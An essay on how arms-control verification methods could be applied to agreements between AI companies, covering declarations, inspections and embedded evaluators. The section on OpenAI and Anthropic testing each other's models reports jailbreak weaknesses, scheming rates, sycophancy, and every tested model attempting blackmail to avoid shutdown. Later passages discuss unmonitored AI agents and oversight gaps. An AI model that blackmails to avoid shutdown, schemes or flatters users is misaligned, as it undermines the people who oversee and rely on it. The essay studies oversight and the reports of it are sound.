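The IAEA compares sources to improve its chances of detecting violations. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes three streams of information: what a state reports, what the agency collects through inspections and other fieldwork, and everything else, including news and reports by other states. Analysts review each state about once a year and look for contradictions between the streams. One of the state's reports is a physical inventory listing, which itemises the nuclear material at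 a facility. The agency uses it to calculate whether any material is missing.

Krawec examined 24 of the agency's tools and discussed in detail how AI governance could borrow three of them:

- **The open-source database** collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts about nuclear activities twice a day. Software tags each item by country and facility, and analysts correct the tags. Krawec rates an AI version as highly feasible because independent researchers could build one without anyone's permission.
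- **The voluntary reporting scheme** lets states report more than they must, or more often. AI companies could likewise publish summaries of their compute use and the results of adversarial tests. Krawec rates this as moderately feasible, since it depends on the companies' willingness.
- **The inventory listing** would become a confidential list of the chips and other hardware in each data centre. Krawec gives it a low rating because it needs a central body with the power to demand the list.

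The low rating is probably too pessimistic for an agreement between companies. Such an agreement could name an accounting firm to receive the lists and make filing them a condition of membership, though this would not bind a company that refused to join. The database is mainly a way to test cooperation, and it would be much more useful if the companies had made declarations that could be checked against it.

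### What companies could declare

Most of the treaty measures have a plausible equivalent in the AI industry.

| Treaty measure | Equivalent between AI companies |
|---|---|
| Data exchange | A register of large training runs, with the dates, site and FLOP of each |
| Unique identifiers | A number for each run and for each model that comes out of it |
| Notification of a change | Advance notice of a large run or a new internal deployment |
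| Notification of an accidental loss | A report of a safety incident |
| Telemetry exchange | A published risk report, with the test data behind it |
| Open display of bombers | A model lent to a rival for testing |

Advance notice would add most to what outsiders can already see. If a company announces a 40-day training run a month before it starts, its rivals can watch the site during the run. Notice of a new internal deployment would give outsiders a date that only the company would otherwise know. Such notice would also reveal to rivals that the company has a stronger model, so companies would probably want it to go to a third party, and antitrust law may require that.

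Rival AI companies already share some sensitive information. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, about attempts to copy their models. But that information concerns misconduct by outsiders, whereas a register would require each company to report on its own activities.

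### What the law requires

California law now requires some of this disclosure. SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Normally every three months, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use of their models.

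Developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days, but a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The breach at Hugging Face caused no reported injuries, so it would have had to qualify under a separate clause about models that deceive their developers.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and it sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Neither law creates a register of training runs or requires a company to announce one in advance. The European Union's AI Act comes closer by requiring a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has reached, or will reach, 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Under all these laws, companies report to governments or the public, and a rival has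 no right to see the confidential filings.

SB 53 could still help companies that want to bind one another. A large developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its own framework, and it faces penalties of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to follow the framework. If several companies wrote the same waiting period into their frameworks, each would have made a declaration that California could enforce, and an engineer who reported a breach to the state would be reporting a suspected violation of law. However, a company may rewrite its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

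Everything else in the table is voluntary, including giving advance notice, sharing the data behind a risk report and lending models to rivals. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, wants Congress to legislate on some of these measures, including incident reports and how companies manage the risks of automating AI research. It argues that policymakers need more information than open letters and the companies' private studies provide.

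### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI ran its internal safety tests on its rival Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic ran its own tests on OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI, 2025). The companies published their findings in August. All the models were already on sale. OpenAI accessed Claude through an API, an interface that lets outside software send requests to a model and receive its answers, but did not receive the model's weights.

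Both companies relaxed some safeguards that operate outside the model and can interrupt a test. They left in place the training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, because it was part of what the testers wanted to measure.

OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at obeying a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They were weaker than o3 and o4-mini against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's training. On questions meant to provoke false statements, they declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. In tests, o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of scheming.

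In Anthropic's tests, summarised in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped simulated users with drug synthesis, biological weapons and terrorist attacks much more readily than o3 or the Claude models did. But o3 behaved better than Anthropic's Opus 4 on most measures. Every model tested, from either company, would attempt blackmail to avoid being shut down if the scenario gave it a strong enough reason. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* adds that Anthropic found some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, in every model except o3.

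The comparisons are rough. OpenAI had developed some of its prompts by attacking its own models and then reused them on Claude, which may have had different weak points. Anthropic relied heavily on Claude to score the answers, and some of its methods did not suit OpenAI's interface. Still, each company agreed to let a competitor publish unflattering results about its models. In its post, OpenAI directed readers to Anthropic's report and acknowledged that Anthropic had found room for improvement.

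The companies have not repeated the tests. Shortly after them, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude, alleging a breach of the terms that forbid using Claude to improve competing products. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, said the two events were unrelated, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the companies had discussed a second round earlier that year, this time legally binding. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models and promised to keep none of the other's data, according to a Chinese summary of the story, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*. The terms would have excluded unreleased models.

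OpenAI and Anthropic's talks on testing each other's models reached the contract stage, but the companies dropped them for reasons that nobody has made public. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, suggests two plausible obstacles. A tester can use a model's answers to train a cheaper imitation, and if a company releases a model after a rival's written warning, anyone who later sues the company can use the warning as evidence. This legal risk gives a company a reason to avoid learning about its own model's faults, but a rule that applied to every company would largely remove that reason.

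### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A company can also let an outsider check its declaration before rivals have to rely on it. Anthropic tried this in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic released the report together with a review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

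In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report. One section argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR reviewed that section with access to some non-public material and found in May that it did not adequately support its conclusion.

Much of the problem was a survey about how people at Anthropic used the model. METR judged that the results provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic's summary had counted one missing response as a negative one. The argument also didn't account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research well before automating it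 completely.

METR nevertheless agreed with the report's conclusion. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone, but that it had since been persuaded by its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of any public reports of the model automating a key field. The miscounted response was a small inaccuracy, and the neglected path to danger was an omission.

Anthropic also prepared changes to the section, which METR covered in an updated review. Competitors such as Google can read both reviews to learn how far to trust Anthropic's account without seeing the material behind it. However, Anthropic decided what to submit for review, and METR could not tell from a written report what Anthropic had left out of its files. METR has since worked inside the company.

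### Three declared runs and a possible fourth

Suppose the companies agree to a compute limit of 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and a register of every run above 10<sup>26</sup>. One company declares three runs for the year at its 100-megawatt site, each of just over 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the last ending in September. At the speed estimated earlier for such a site, each would have taken about 40 days. In December, a former employee mentions a model that is not in the register. Thermal images show the site's cooling equipment running steadily at full load for 45 days in October and November.

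The images conflict with the register, which indicates that the company made no large run in those weeks. Without the register, they would reveal almost nothing, because data centres are often busy. At full speed, 45 days would yield about 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, just above the threshold for declaring a run. But the power estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, so the true figure might lie anywhere between 0.5 and 2.2 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Rivals therefore have good reason to ask the company about the activity, but not yet to accuse it of making an undeclared run.

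The company might answer that the chips were serving customers or that another firm had rented them. Both answers are specific enough to be checked against usage logs or a lease. It might instead say the work was a second stage of the September run, which it had already declared. The two stages together would come to about 2.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. If the agreement counts stages together, the company would be denying that it left a run off its register, but admitting that the September entry was incorrect and that the run probably exceeded the limit.

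If the fourth run was real and separate, it may have stayed within the compute limit, and the violation would be the failure to declare it. An honest company could make the same mistake through poor record-keeping, so the agreement would need a procedure for correcting entries, with corrections made only after a rival's question treated with more suspicion. Either way, the dispute now concerns only one site and 45 days of records, which the company still holds and someone would have to inspect in person.

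### What declarations can check

A register works well for the compute limit because rivals can compare its entries with the chips and electricity each company appears to have. This comparison can expose a large omission but not a small one, because a small amount of unreported compute could be mistaken for customer traffic or experiments.

A declaration gives outsiders the start date of the waiting period, which they otherwise lack. A company that reports having a much stronger model on 1 March commits to not using that model to work on its successor until at least the end of April. An employee, or an internal document that surfaces in a lawsuit, could later contradict the declaration. Whether a model is "much stronger" would be a matter of opinion unless the companies published results on an agreed set of tests. Even then, a company could declare the correct date and break the rule the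 next day without leaving any sign visible to outsiders.

The pre-release test is the easiest of the four to document. The company names the testers, who confirm the dates and identify the version they examined. Cross-tests under the terms used in 2025 or discussed in 2026 would not satisfy the provision, because those terms covered only models already on the market. A declaration also can't establish that customers received the version the testers examined, unless the company adds some form of cryptographic proof.

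Declarations are weakest on internal monitoring. A company can state how many agents it runs and claim to monitor all of them. A single incident involving an unmonitored agent would disprove that claim, and incident reports could reveal one. But the company would first have to notice the incident, and it is most likely to miss misconduct by agents it doesn't monitor.

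## On-site inspection

Some evidence exists only inside a party's own facilities, but governments resisted admitting inspectors for most of the Cold War. Soviet officials called on-site inspection legalised espionage, and they had reason to fear it because around 1960 inspectors would have found far fewer long-range missiles than Soviet leaders implied they had.

In early 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to investigate suspicious tremors, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. That year's nuclear test ban left underground tests legal, in part because the two governments could not agree on a number, according to Woolf's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011). Other treaties of the period allowed inspections only in places such as Antarctica and the moon, where no party was supposed to have any weapons.

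Soviet policy changed under Mikhail Gorbachev, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 was the first to open Soviet and American military sites to extensive inspection. The American government had proposed short-notice inspections of almost any suspicious site, but it dropped the proposal in August 1987 after its intelligence agencies and defence contractors considered what Soviet inspectors might see on their premises. AI companies may also be reluctant to accept the inspections they want to impose on others.

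### What sets off an inspection

START I provided for 12 types of inspection. Inspectors checked the totals supplied by satellites and data exchanges. Woolf stresses that the inspections were not meant as an independent source of information.

Baseline inspections checked the opening declaration, because an uncorrected error there would have carried over into every later update. Each side could visit every declared facility once, between 45 and 165 days after the treaty took effect.

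Routine inspections then tested whether the list was still accurate. They shared a quota of 15 a year with visits to "suspect sites", which the parties had listed in advance. Other inspections followed events such as the closure of a base or the destruction of a missile. After mobile missiles dispersed for an exercise, the other side could inspect up to 40% of the bases involved, chosen at random, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

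Inspectors used ten short-notice inspections a year to check whether a given missile carried more warheads than its owner had declared. These inspections could not establish the total number of warheads, but the host risked being caught if it overloaded any missile, because it did not know which one the inspectors would pick.

A factory can build missiles between visits, so the INF Treaty also allowed continuous monitoring at one plant in each country. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari describe in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* how thirty American inspectors lived beside the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years. They checked departing trucks for the banned SS-20 missile, while Soviet inspectors did the same job outside the Hercules plant at Magna, Utah. The Votkinsk factory was still building a permitted missile, the SS-25, so the Soviet Union could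 not simply close it. American monitors stayed there under START I until December 2009. One of them found the work "very monotonous" because months could pass without a missile to inspect.

All these inspections could take place without anyone alleging a violation. In a challenge inspection, by contrast, one party accuses another of cheating at a particular place, which may not be on any list, and demands that inspectors go there at once.

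### A New START inspection from notice to report

New START, in force from 2011, simplified the inspection system. Each side could carry out ten Type One inspections a year at missile, submarine and bomber bases, and eight Type Two inspections, mostly at storage, repair and test sites. START I had allowed 28 comparable short-notice visits, but New START let inspectors check a base's records and count warheads on the same trip.

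*New START ABA*, an article-by-article analysis of the treaty, sets out the procedure. To inspect a Russian missile base, the United States had to give at least 32 hours' notice that up to ten inspectors were coming, without naming the base. At the airport, Russian escorts examined the team's equipment. The team leader named the base within four hours of landing. The base then had one hour to stop moving missiles, opening silos and working on warheads, and the escorts had 24 hours to get the team there. If fewer than half of the base's deployed missiles were present, the team could choose another base or go home without using up one of the ten allowed inspections.

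When the inspectors arrived, their escorts briefed them for no more than an hour and gave them written figures, including the number of warheads on each deployed missile. The team leader picked the missile to be opened only after receiving these figures. This order mattered because Russia had committed itself to a figure for every missile before it knew which one the inspectors would check.

The hosts could cover each warhead, which hid its design but not its presence. The inspectors counted the covers, read the serial numbers of other missiles and measured whatever they needed to identify. They could not use cameras. If a question about an object remained unresolved, the Russians photographed it, and each side attached a copy to its inspection report. The inspectors could not publish what they learned unless both governments agreed.

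No team has made such a trip since early 2020, when the parties stopped inspections because of the pandemic. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues write in *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) that Russia formally halted them in August 2022, six months before it suspended the treaty. The United States revoked Russian inspectors' visas in June 2023.

New START expired in February 2026 and has not been replaced, so neither the United States nor Russia has the right to inspect the other's long-range nuclear forces. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), President Trump turned down President Putin's offer to keep observing the treaty's main limits, and his secretary of state called for arms control that includes China. The leaders of the three countries met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks,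 but negotiations on a new treaty have not begun.

### Inspectors in private factories

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a closer precedent for AI companies. Many ingredients of chemical weapons also go into plastics, pesticides or medicines, so a ban that covered only military sites would have been easy to evade. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) therefore inspects private plants whose owners have broken no rule and have trade secrets to protect.

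Governments declare the plants in their territory that make or use certain chemicals above set quantities. The OPCW chooses which plants to visit and gives 48 hours' notice to those that handle the more dangerous of these chemicals, and five days' notice to most others. Inspectors tour the plant, compare its records with the declaration and may take samples, looking especially for chemicals that should not be there. Inspecting an ordinary plant should take no more than a day. Under US federal regulations (eCFR), a company has four hours after receiving notice to consent to the inspection. If it does not, the government seeks a warrant.

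The OPCW's budget provides for 241 industry inspections in 2027. The UK government's *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties* describes this as a return to that number after a lower one for 2026. The UK was still calling for the number to be restored in March 2026, in its *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*. Even a well-established inspectorate depends on its members' willingness to fund it every year.

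The Convention also lets any member state demand a challenge inspection of another. The inspection team can arrive as little as 12 hours after the accused state learns of the demand, and Wasil and colleagues note that the accused state cannot refuse. Congress nevertheless gave the American president the power to refuse a challenge inspection on grounds of national security. No state has ever requested one, so neither rule has been tested.

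A state that formally accuses another may have to reveal how it learned of the suspected site. The accused state can take more than four days to let inspectors past the perimeter, which may be long enough to clean up a small laboratory. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused appears innocent, and the accuser looks reckless and may face a demand for an inspection in return. Governments have usually preferred to ask for explanations in private. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that states do not bring formal challenges when the violator is backed by a great power.

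The OPCW's *Annual UNSG Report on Measures to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons* (2026) refers to gaps and inconsistencies that OPCW staff found in Syria's declaration over 11 years. Other members had strong grounds to request a challenge inspection of Syria, which had Russia's support, but they relied on fact-finding missions and a team that kept questioning the declaration. In 2025, after the Assad government had fallen, the new authorities cooperated, and inspectors visited undeclared sites, took samples and interviewed former officials. The OPCW still trains its staff for challenge inspections. The threat of such inspections may have deterred some cheating, but nobody can measure how much.

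### Rivals, international bodies and hired inspectors

An agreement between AI companies would need to specify who inspects. At a two-day research event in April 2026, the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University examined how treaties have assigned that role. Participants used a database of arms-control agreements that includes 99 verification mechanisms created between 1959 and 2015.

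Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, found that the parties inspect each other under 58 of the 61 mechanisms in two-party agreements. A rival state is motivated to inspect carefully, knows what to look for, and doesn't have to trust anyone else's report. But an OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic would learn commercially valuable ideas, and might have a business reason to exaggerate a fault. Antitrust law would be a further obstacle.

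International bodies are much more common when many states are involved. They carry out only 21% of all the mechanisms in the database, but 9 of the 13 that deal with challenges. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest this is because states can't easily coordinate hundreds of mutual inspections and because a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political. No such body exists for AI, and staffing one would be expensive. Inspectors at the OPCW and the IAEA earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies earn $500,000 to $3 million.

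A hired third party is the easiest inspector to obtain. The Accord's signers have already promised to hire external auditors. But the inspected company chooses the auditor, pays it and can replace it with a more lenient one. An agreement could fix much of this by having the companies pay into a common fund, assigning auditors by lot and sending their conclusions to all the parties.

Chennery and colleagues recommend that, in the near term, governments inspect AI companies directly while states lay the groundwork for an international inspectorate. This is sensible, since a government can compel access and sells no competing model. However, the database offers little support for this recommendation because its agreements are between states. Domestic precedents, such as bank supervision, are more relevant. The database's figures are also based on what treaties permit, not what inspectors have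 done, so a challenge procedure that nobody has ever used counts as much as the most frequently used routine one.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a multilateral treaty with a new organisation that would continuously monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, and send inspectors when something looked wrong. Their most useful idea is that an unexplained anomaly in computing activity would trigger an inspection automatically, so no state would have to accuse another. They admit that the comparison with weapons is imperfect. The same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors would have to judge what a system can do as well as what is present. AI also changes every 6 to 24 months, and inspection procedures would have to keep up.

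### Inspection clauses for AI companies

Each type of inspection can become a clause in an agreement between companies. The quotas and notice periods would be open to negotiation, but a first draft might look like this:

| Type | Site | Trigger | Notice | Inspector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Every declared data centre | The agreement takes effect | Two weeks | Audit firm assigned by lot |
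| Routine | A data centre and its usage logs | Yearly quota, with sites chosen at random | 48 hours | Audit firm assigned by lot |
| Event-based | Offices and code records of the research staff | A company declares a much stronger model | 24 hours | Technical evaluators paid from the common fund |
| Short-notice | Offices where staff run AI agents, and the agents' logs | Yearly quota, on a date the inspectors choose | Four hours | Technical evaluators paid from the common fund |
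| Continuous | Computer logs of the largest data centres | None, since it never stops | None | Third party that receives the logs as they are written |
| Challenge | Any site, declared or not | An accusation or an automatic alarm | 12 hours | Government agency |

The routine clause resembles a proposal in Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). Auditors of the largest data centres would receive detailed but anonymised usage reports, and inspectors would later check that the site matched the reports and that nobody had tampered with the chips. One method Belfield cites is to send a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what work it is doing.

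The New START freeze on movement would not transfer well, because an engineer in another city can stop a training run or delete its log in seconds, whereas a missile crew cannot remove or hide a missile within an hour. The companies would have to secure the evidence before they received notice of an inspection. Every few minutes, each data centre could send the third party a fingerprint of its logs, which is a short code calculated from the files that changes if anyone alters them. The third party would not be able to read the logs, but inspectors could later use the fingerprints to tell whether someone had rewritten them.

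The other half of the New START procedure is easy to apply to AI companies. A company would give inspectors a written list of the agents it was running or the jobs on its chips, and the inspectors would then choose which entries to examine.

Automatic inspections would have helped with the suspected fourth training run, which rivals had firm grounds to question only in December, after a former employee spoke up. If the agreement had required an inspection whenever a site's electricity meter showed ten days at full load with no matching entry in the register, inspectors would have arrived in October. By then, the site could have completed at most about 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, roughly a quarter of the declaration threshold. The inspection would not have depended on anyone making an accusation or on a former employee taking a legal risk.

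A data centre that serves customers may run at full load for weeks, causing false alarms. If most alarms were false, the companies would soon press for a higher threshold. They could reduce the problem by declaring heavy customer traffic in advance, but a cheating company could make the same declaration, so inspectors would need to check a sample of the declarations too.

### Reciprocity among six unequal companies

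*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026), another study from the Uppsala event, examined why some treaties have stricter verification than others. It scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on matters such as how deep inspectors could go and whether a party could delay them. START I scored highest at 59, followed by New START at 57 and the INF Treaty at 54, though the scores depend partly on weights the researchers chose. They attribute the high scores to Washington and Moscow having equal reason, and equal ability, to demand thorough verification of each other.

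Reciprocity also helped keep inspections going. A government that obstructed the other side's inspectors could expect its own inspectors to be obstructed on their next visit, and would lose information it valued. This worked as long as both sides valued the information more than they disliked being inspected.

The six companies that signed the Accord differ greatly. Google owns data centres around the world and designs its own AI chips. Anthropic rents much of its computing capacity, some of it from Google, so inspectors checking on Anthropic may need to enter a competitor's building. Nvidia earns most of its money by selling chips to the others. Equal inspection quotas would therefore burden some companies more than others. Equal access would benefit a company that is behind more than the leader, because it could learn a great deal from inspecting the leader, which would learn little in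 return.

A company that is behind may also object to the limits themselves. Nuclear diplomacy has run into this problem with China, which has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000. The Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) reports that China has less motivation than the other two to accept a cap.

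The number of companies adds to the difficulty. If each of six companies inspected each of the other five 18 times a year, as New START allows, they would carry out 540 inspections, more than twice the OPCW's planned total for the chemical industry worldwide. Retaliation would be hard to target. If Meta turned inspectors away, OpenAI could respond by refusing inspections too, but with a shared inspectorate this would also stop the four companies that had done nothing wrong from having OpenAI inspected.

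Equality may not be essential, however. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran came fourth in the ranking by Wan and colleagues, with a score of 49, and under it the IAEA inspected Iran but not the other parties. Iran accepted this in exchange for relief from sanctions. The arrangement lasted until the United States withdrew from the deal and reimposed sanctions in 2018, after which Iran reduced its compliance.

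AI companies might likewise accept intrusive inspection if they got something in return. Belfield suggests that governments could make access to large quantities of advanced chips conditional on oversight, which would matter to leading and lagging companies alike. Wan and colleagues are more cautious. They expect reporting duties and agreed triggers to transfer to AI fairly well, but think deep access to systems and training data would be significantly harder to implement and justify.

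### The four provisions under inspection

Inspectors could check the compute limit more precisely than satellites can by counting the chips at a site and comparing the usage logs with the electricity bill. They could also distinguish a training run, which keeps thousands of chips on one job for weeks, from customer traffic, which consists of many small, unrelated requests. This would probably settle the dispute over the 45 days. They would still miss a run at an undeclared site unless an accusation or an alarm led them there.

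On-site inspection helps most with verifying the waiting period, because almost all the evidence is inside company buildings. Code records show who or what wrote each change to the software for the next model, so inspectors could check them for changes the new model made during the 60 to 90 days. Inspectors could also speak to engineers in private. If a company ran the new model under the old one's name, inspectors could detect this by comparing the fingerprint of the weights in use with the one the company had registered.

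For the pre-release test, inspectors could compare the fingerprints of the version that outsiders tested and the weights serving customers. If the two match, the files are the same. Because companies update their models often, the parties would have to agree on how large a change requires a new test. The software around a model, including filters that block dangerous requests, would need a separate check.

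Surprise matters most for verifying the provision on internal monitoring. Inspectors could arrive with four hours' notice, obtain the list of agents then running, choose fifty and ask for each one's monitoring record. If all fifty records were complete, widespread neglect of monitoring would be unlikely, but inspectors can only sample agents on the list. An agent that an engineer had started from a private account with an outside cloud provider would not be on it, and the company might not know it existed.

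## Embedded evaluators in AI companies

In August 2026 a small team from METR, the nonprofit that had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, began working inside the company. Embedded evaluators like these, whose access is close to an employee's, are the nearest thing the AI industry has to on-site inspectors. They resemble the Americans who lived beside the Votkinsk missile factory more than the New START teams that flew in to count warheads, because they stay for weeks and can follow work in progress. Unlike the Votkinsk monitors, who were checking compliance with a treaty, METR came at Anthropic's invitation, and the companies have not yet made an agreement for it to check.

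### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the arrangement on 15 October. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. They can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do.

METR's earlier work for Anthropic gave it far less access. Before the release of Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) tested the model through an API for ten business days, and Anthropic could edit METR's summary before METR signed off on it. METR said it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on a written report. Anthropic could redact the review or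 veto its publication, but did neither.

Anthropic gave up the veto under the October terms, but it can still require METR to redact information in certain categories, and it decides what falls into them. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report on the announcement, gives customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures as examples. METR may tell readers what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether it considers the removal justified, as long as it does not reveal the information itself.

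METR takes no money from Anthropic, although it accepts free use of Claude. Donors fund its work, and METR reported in August that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. Anthropic has also engaged SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and is in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

The largest sums are going to a commercial partner. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says that it and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes attacking models to find their weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards.

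In its October announcement, Anthropic said that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Even if Accenture meets these conditions, it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the leading developers, because it earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation, what evaluators should be allowed to see or how they should report. It aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support evaluators.

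### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's first major product from inside Anthropic was *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. It tried to measure how much faster AI was making Anthropic's research, which is the quantity that Amodei's proposed speed limits would restrict. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

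*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR worked from the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models, internal training metrics and conversations with researchers who could explain them, and that it neither tried the models itself nor asked to. METR also used the date when a model became available to most of Anthropic's employees. A verifier of the waiting period would need that date, which satellites and sales announcements cannot provide.

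Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on clearly specified tasks. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and said it would not be surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The part of the estimate that outsiders can follow is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR calculated that the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Analyzing the data in other ways, such as by assuming a different distribution of task difficulty, gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa notes that most of these analyses fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models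 from all developers, it got 1.4.

Working out how much of the speed-up came from AI was harder still. METR guessed about 80%. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic's pace had doubled, then without AI it would have risen to only about 1.2 times the old rate. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's researchers disagreed about what was, and one named hiring as probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, since an engineer who sets up experiments faster may still have to wait for a training run.

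These ranges matter for any agreement on pace. If the companies had promised not to exceed twice their historical rate, METR could not have determined whether Anthropic had broken the promise, even after eleven weeks inside the company. Few of the uncertainties came from a lack of access. An inspector with full powers would have had to use the same benchmarks, which measure progress imperfectly.

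### What readers could not see

METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a broader power than it described in October.

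Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

Jurkovic and colleagues had worked under a stricter contract, yet nothing they wrote was redacted, probably because a written report contained little that Anthropic minded them repeating. Better access gives an evaluator more to report, including more that the company may want to remove, so rivals can conclude little from a promise of deep access until they know the rules on publication.

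Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between improving models and making them safe, before METR had reached a conclusion. Anthropic was not obliged to continue, and METR was able to disclose the cancellation. Under New START, a host that cancelled a warhead count after inspectors had picked a missile would have breached the treaty. An agreement with a compute limit would need the same rule, because otherwise a company could stop a check as soon as it expected an unfavorable result.

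### The public and private risk reports

METR got a more useful result by comparing Anthropic's public statements with its internal documents. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August 2026 risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

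According to Brinsa, Anthropic said in the public version of the report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

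As a declaration, the public statement was correct but incomplete. Anthropic's best estimate was below 2, as the statement said, but the statement left out how close to 2 the estimate was and how unsure the company was of it. A rival could not have known from the public report that anything was missing. This is the strongest evidence so far that embedded evaluators can find what a declaration leaves out, though they found it by reading a document that Anthropic chose to give them.

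The correction disclosing the gap came in November, nearly three months after the August report. In that time, a company could have completed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days and used its new model to help develop the next one before anyone outside knew there was a question.

### The other companies

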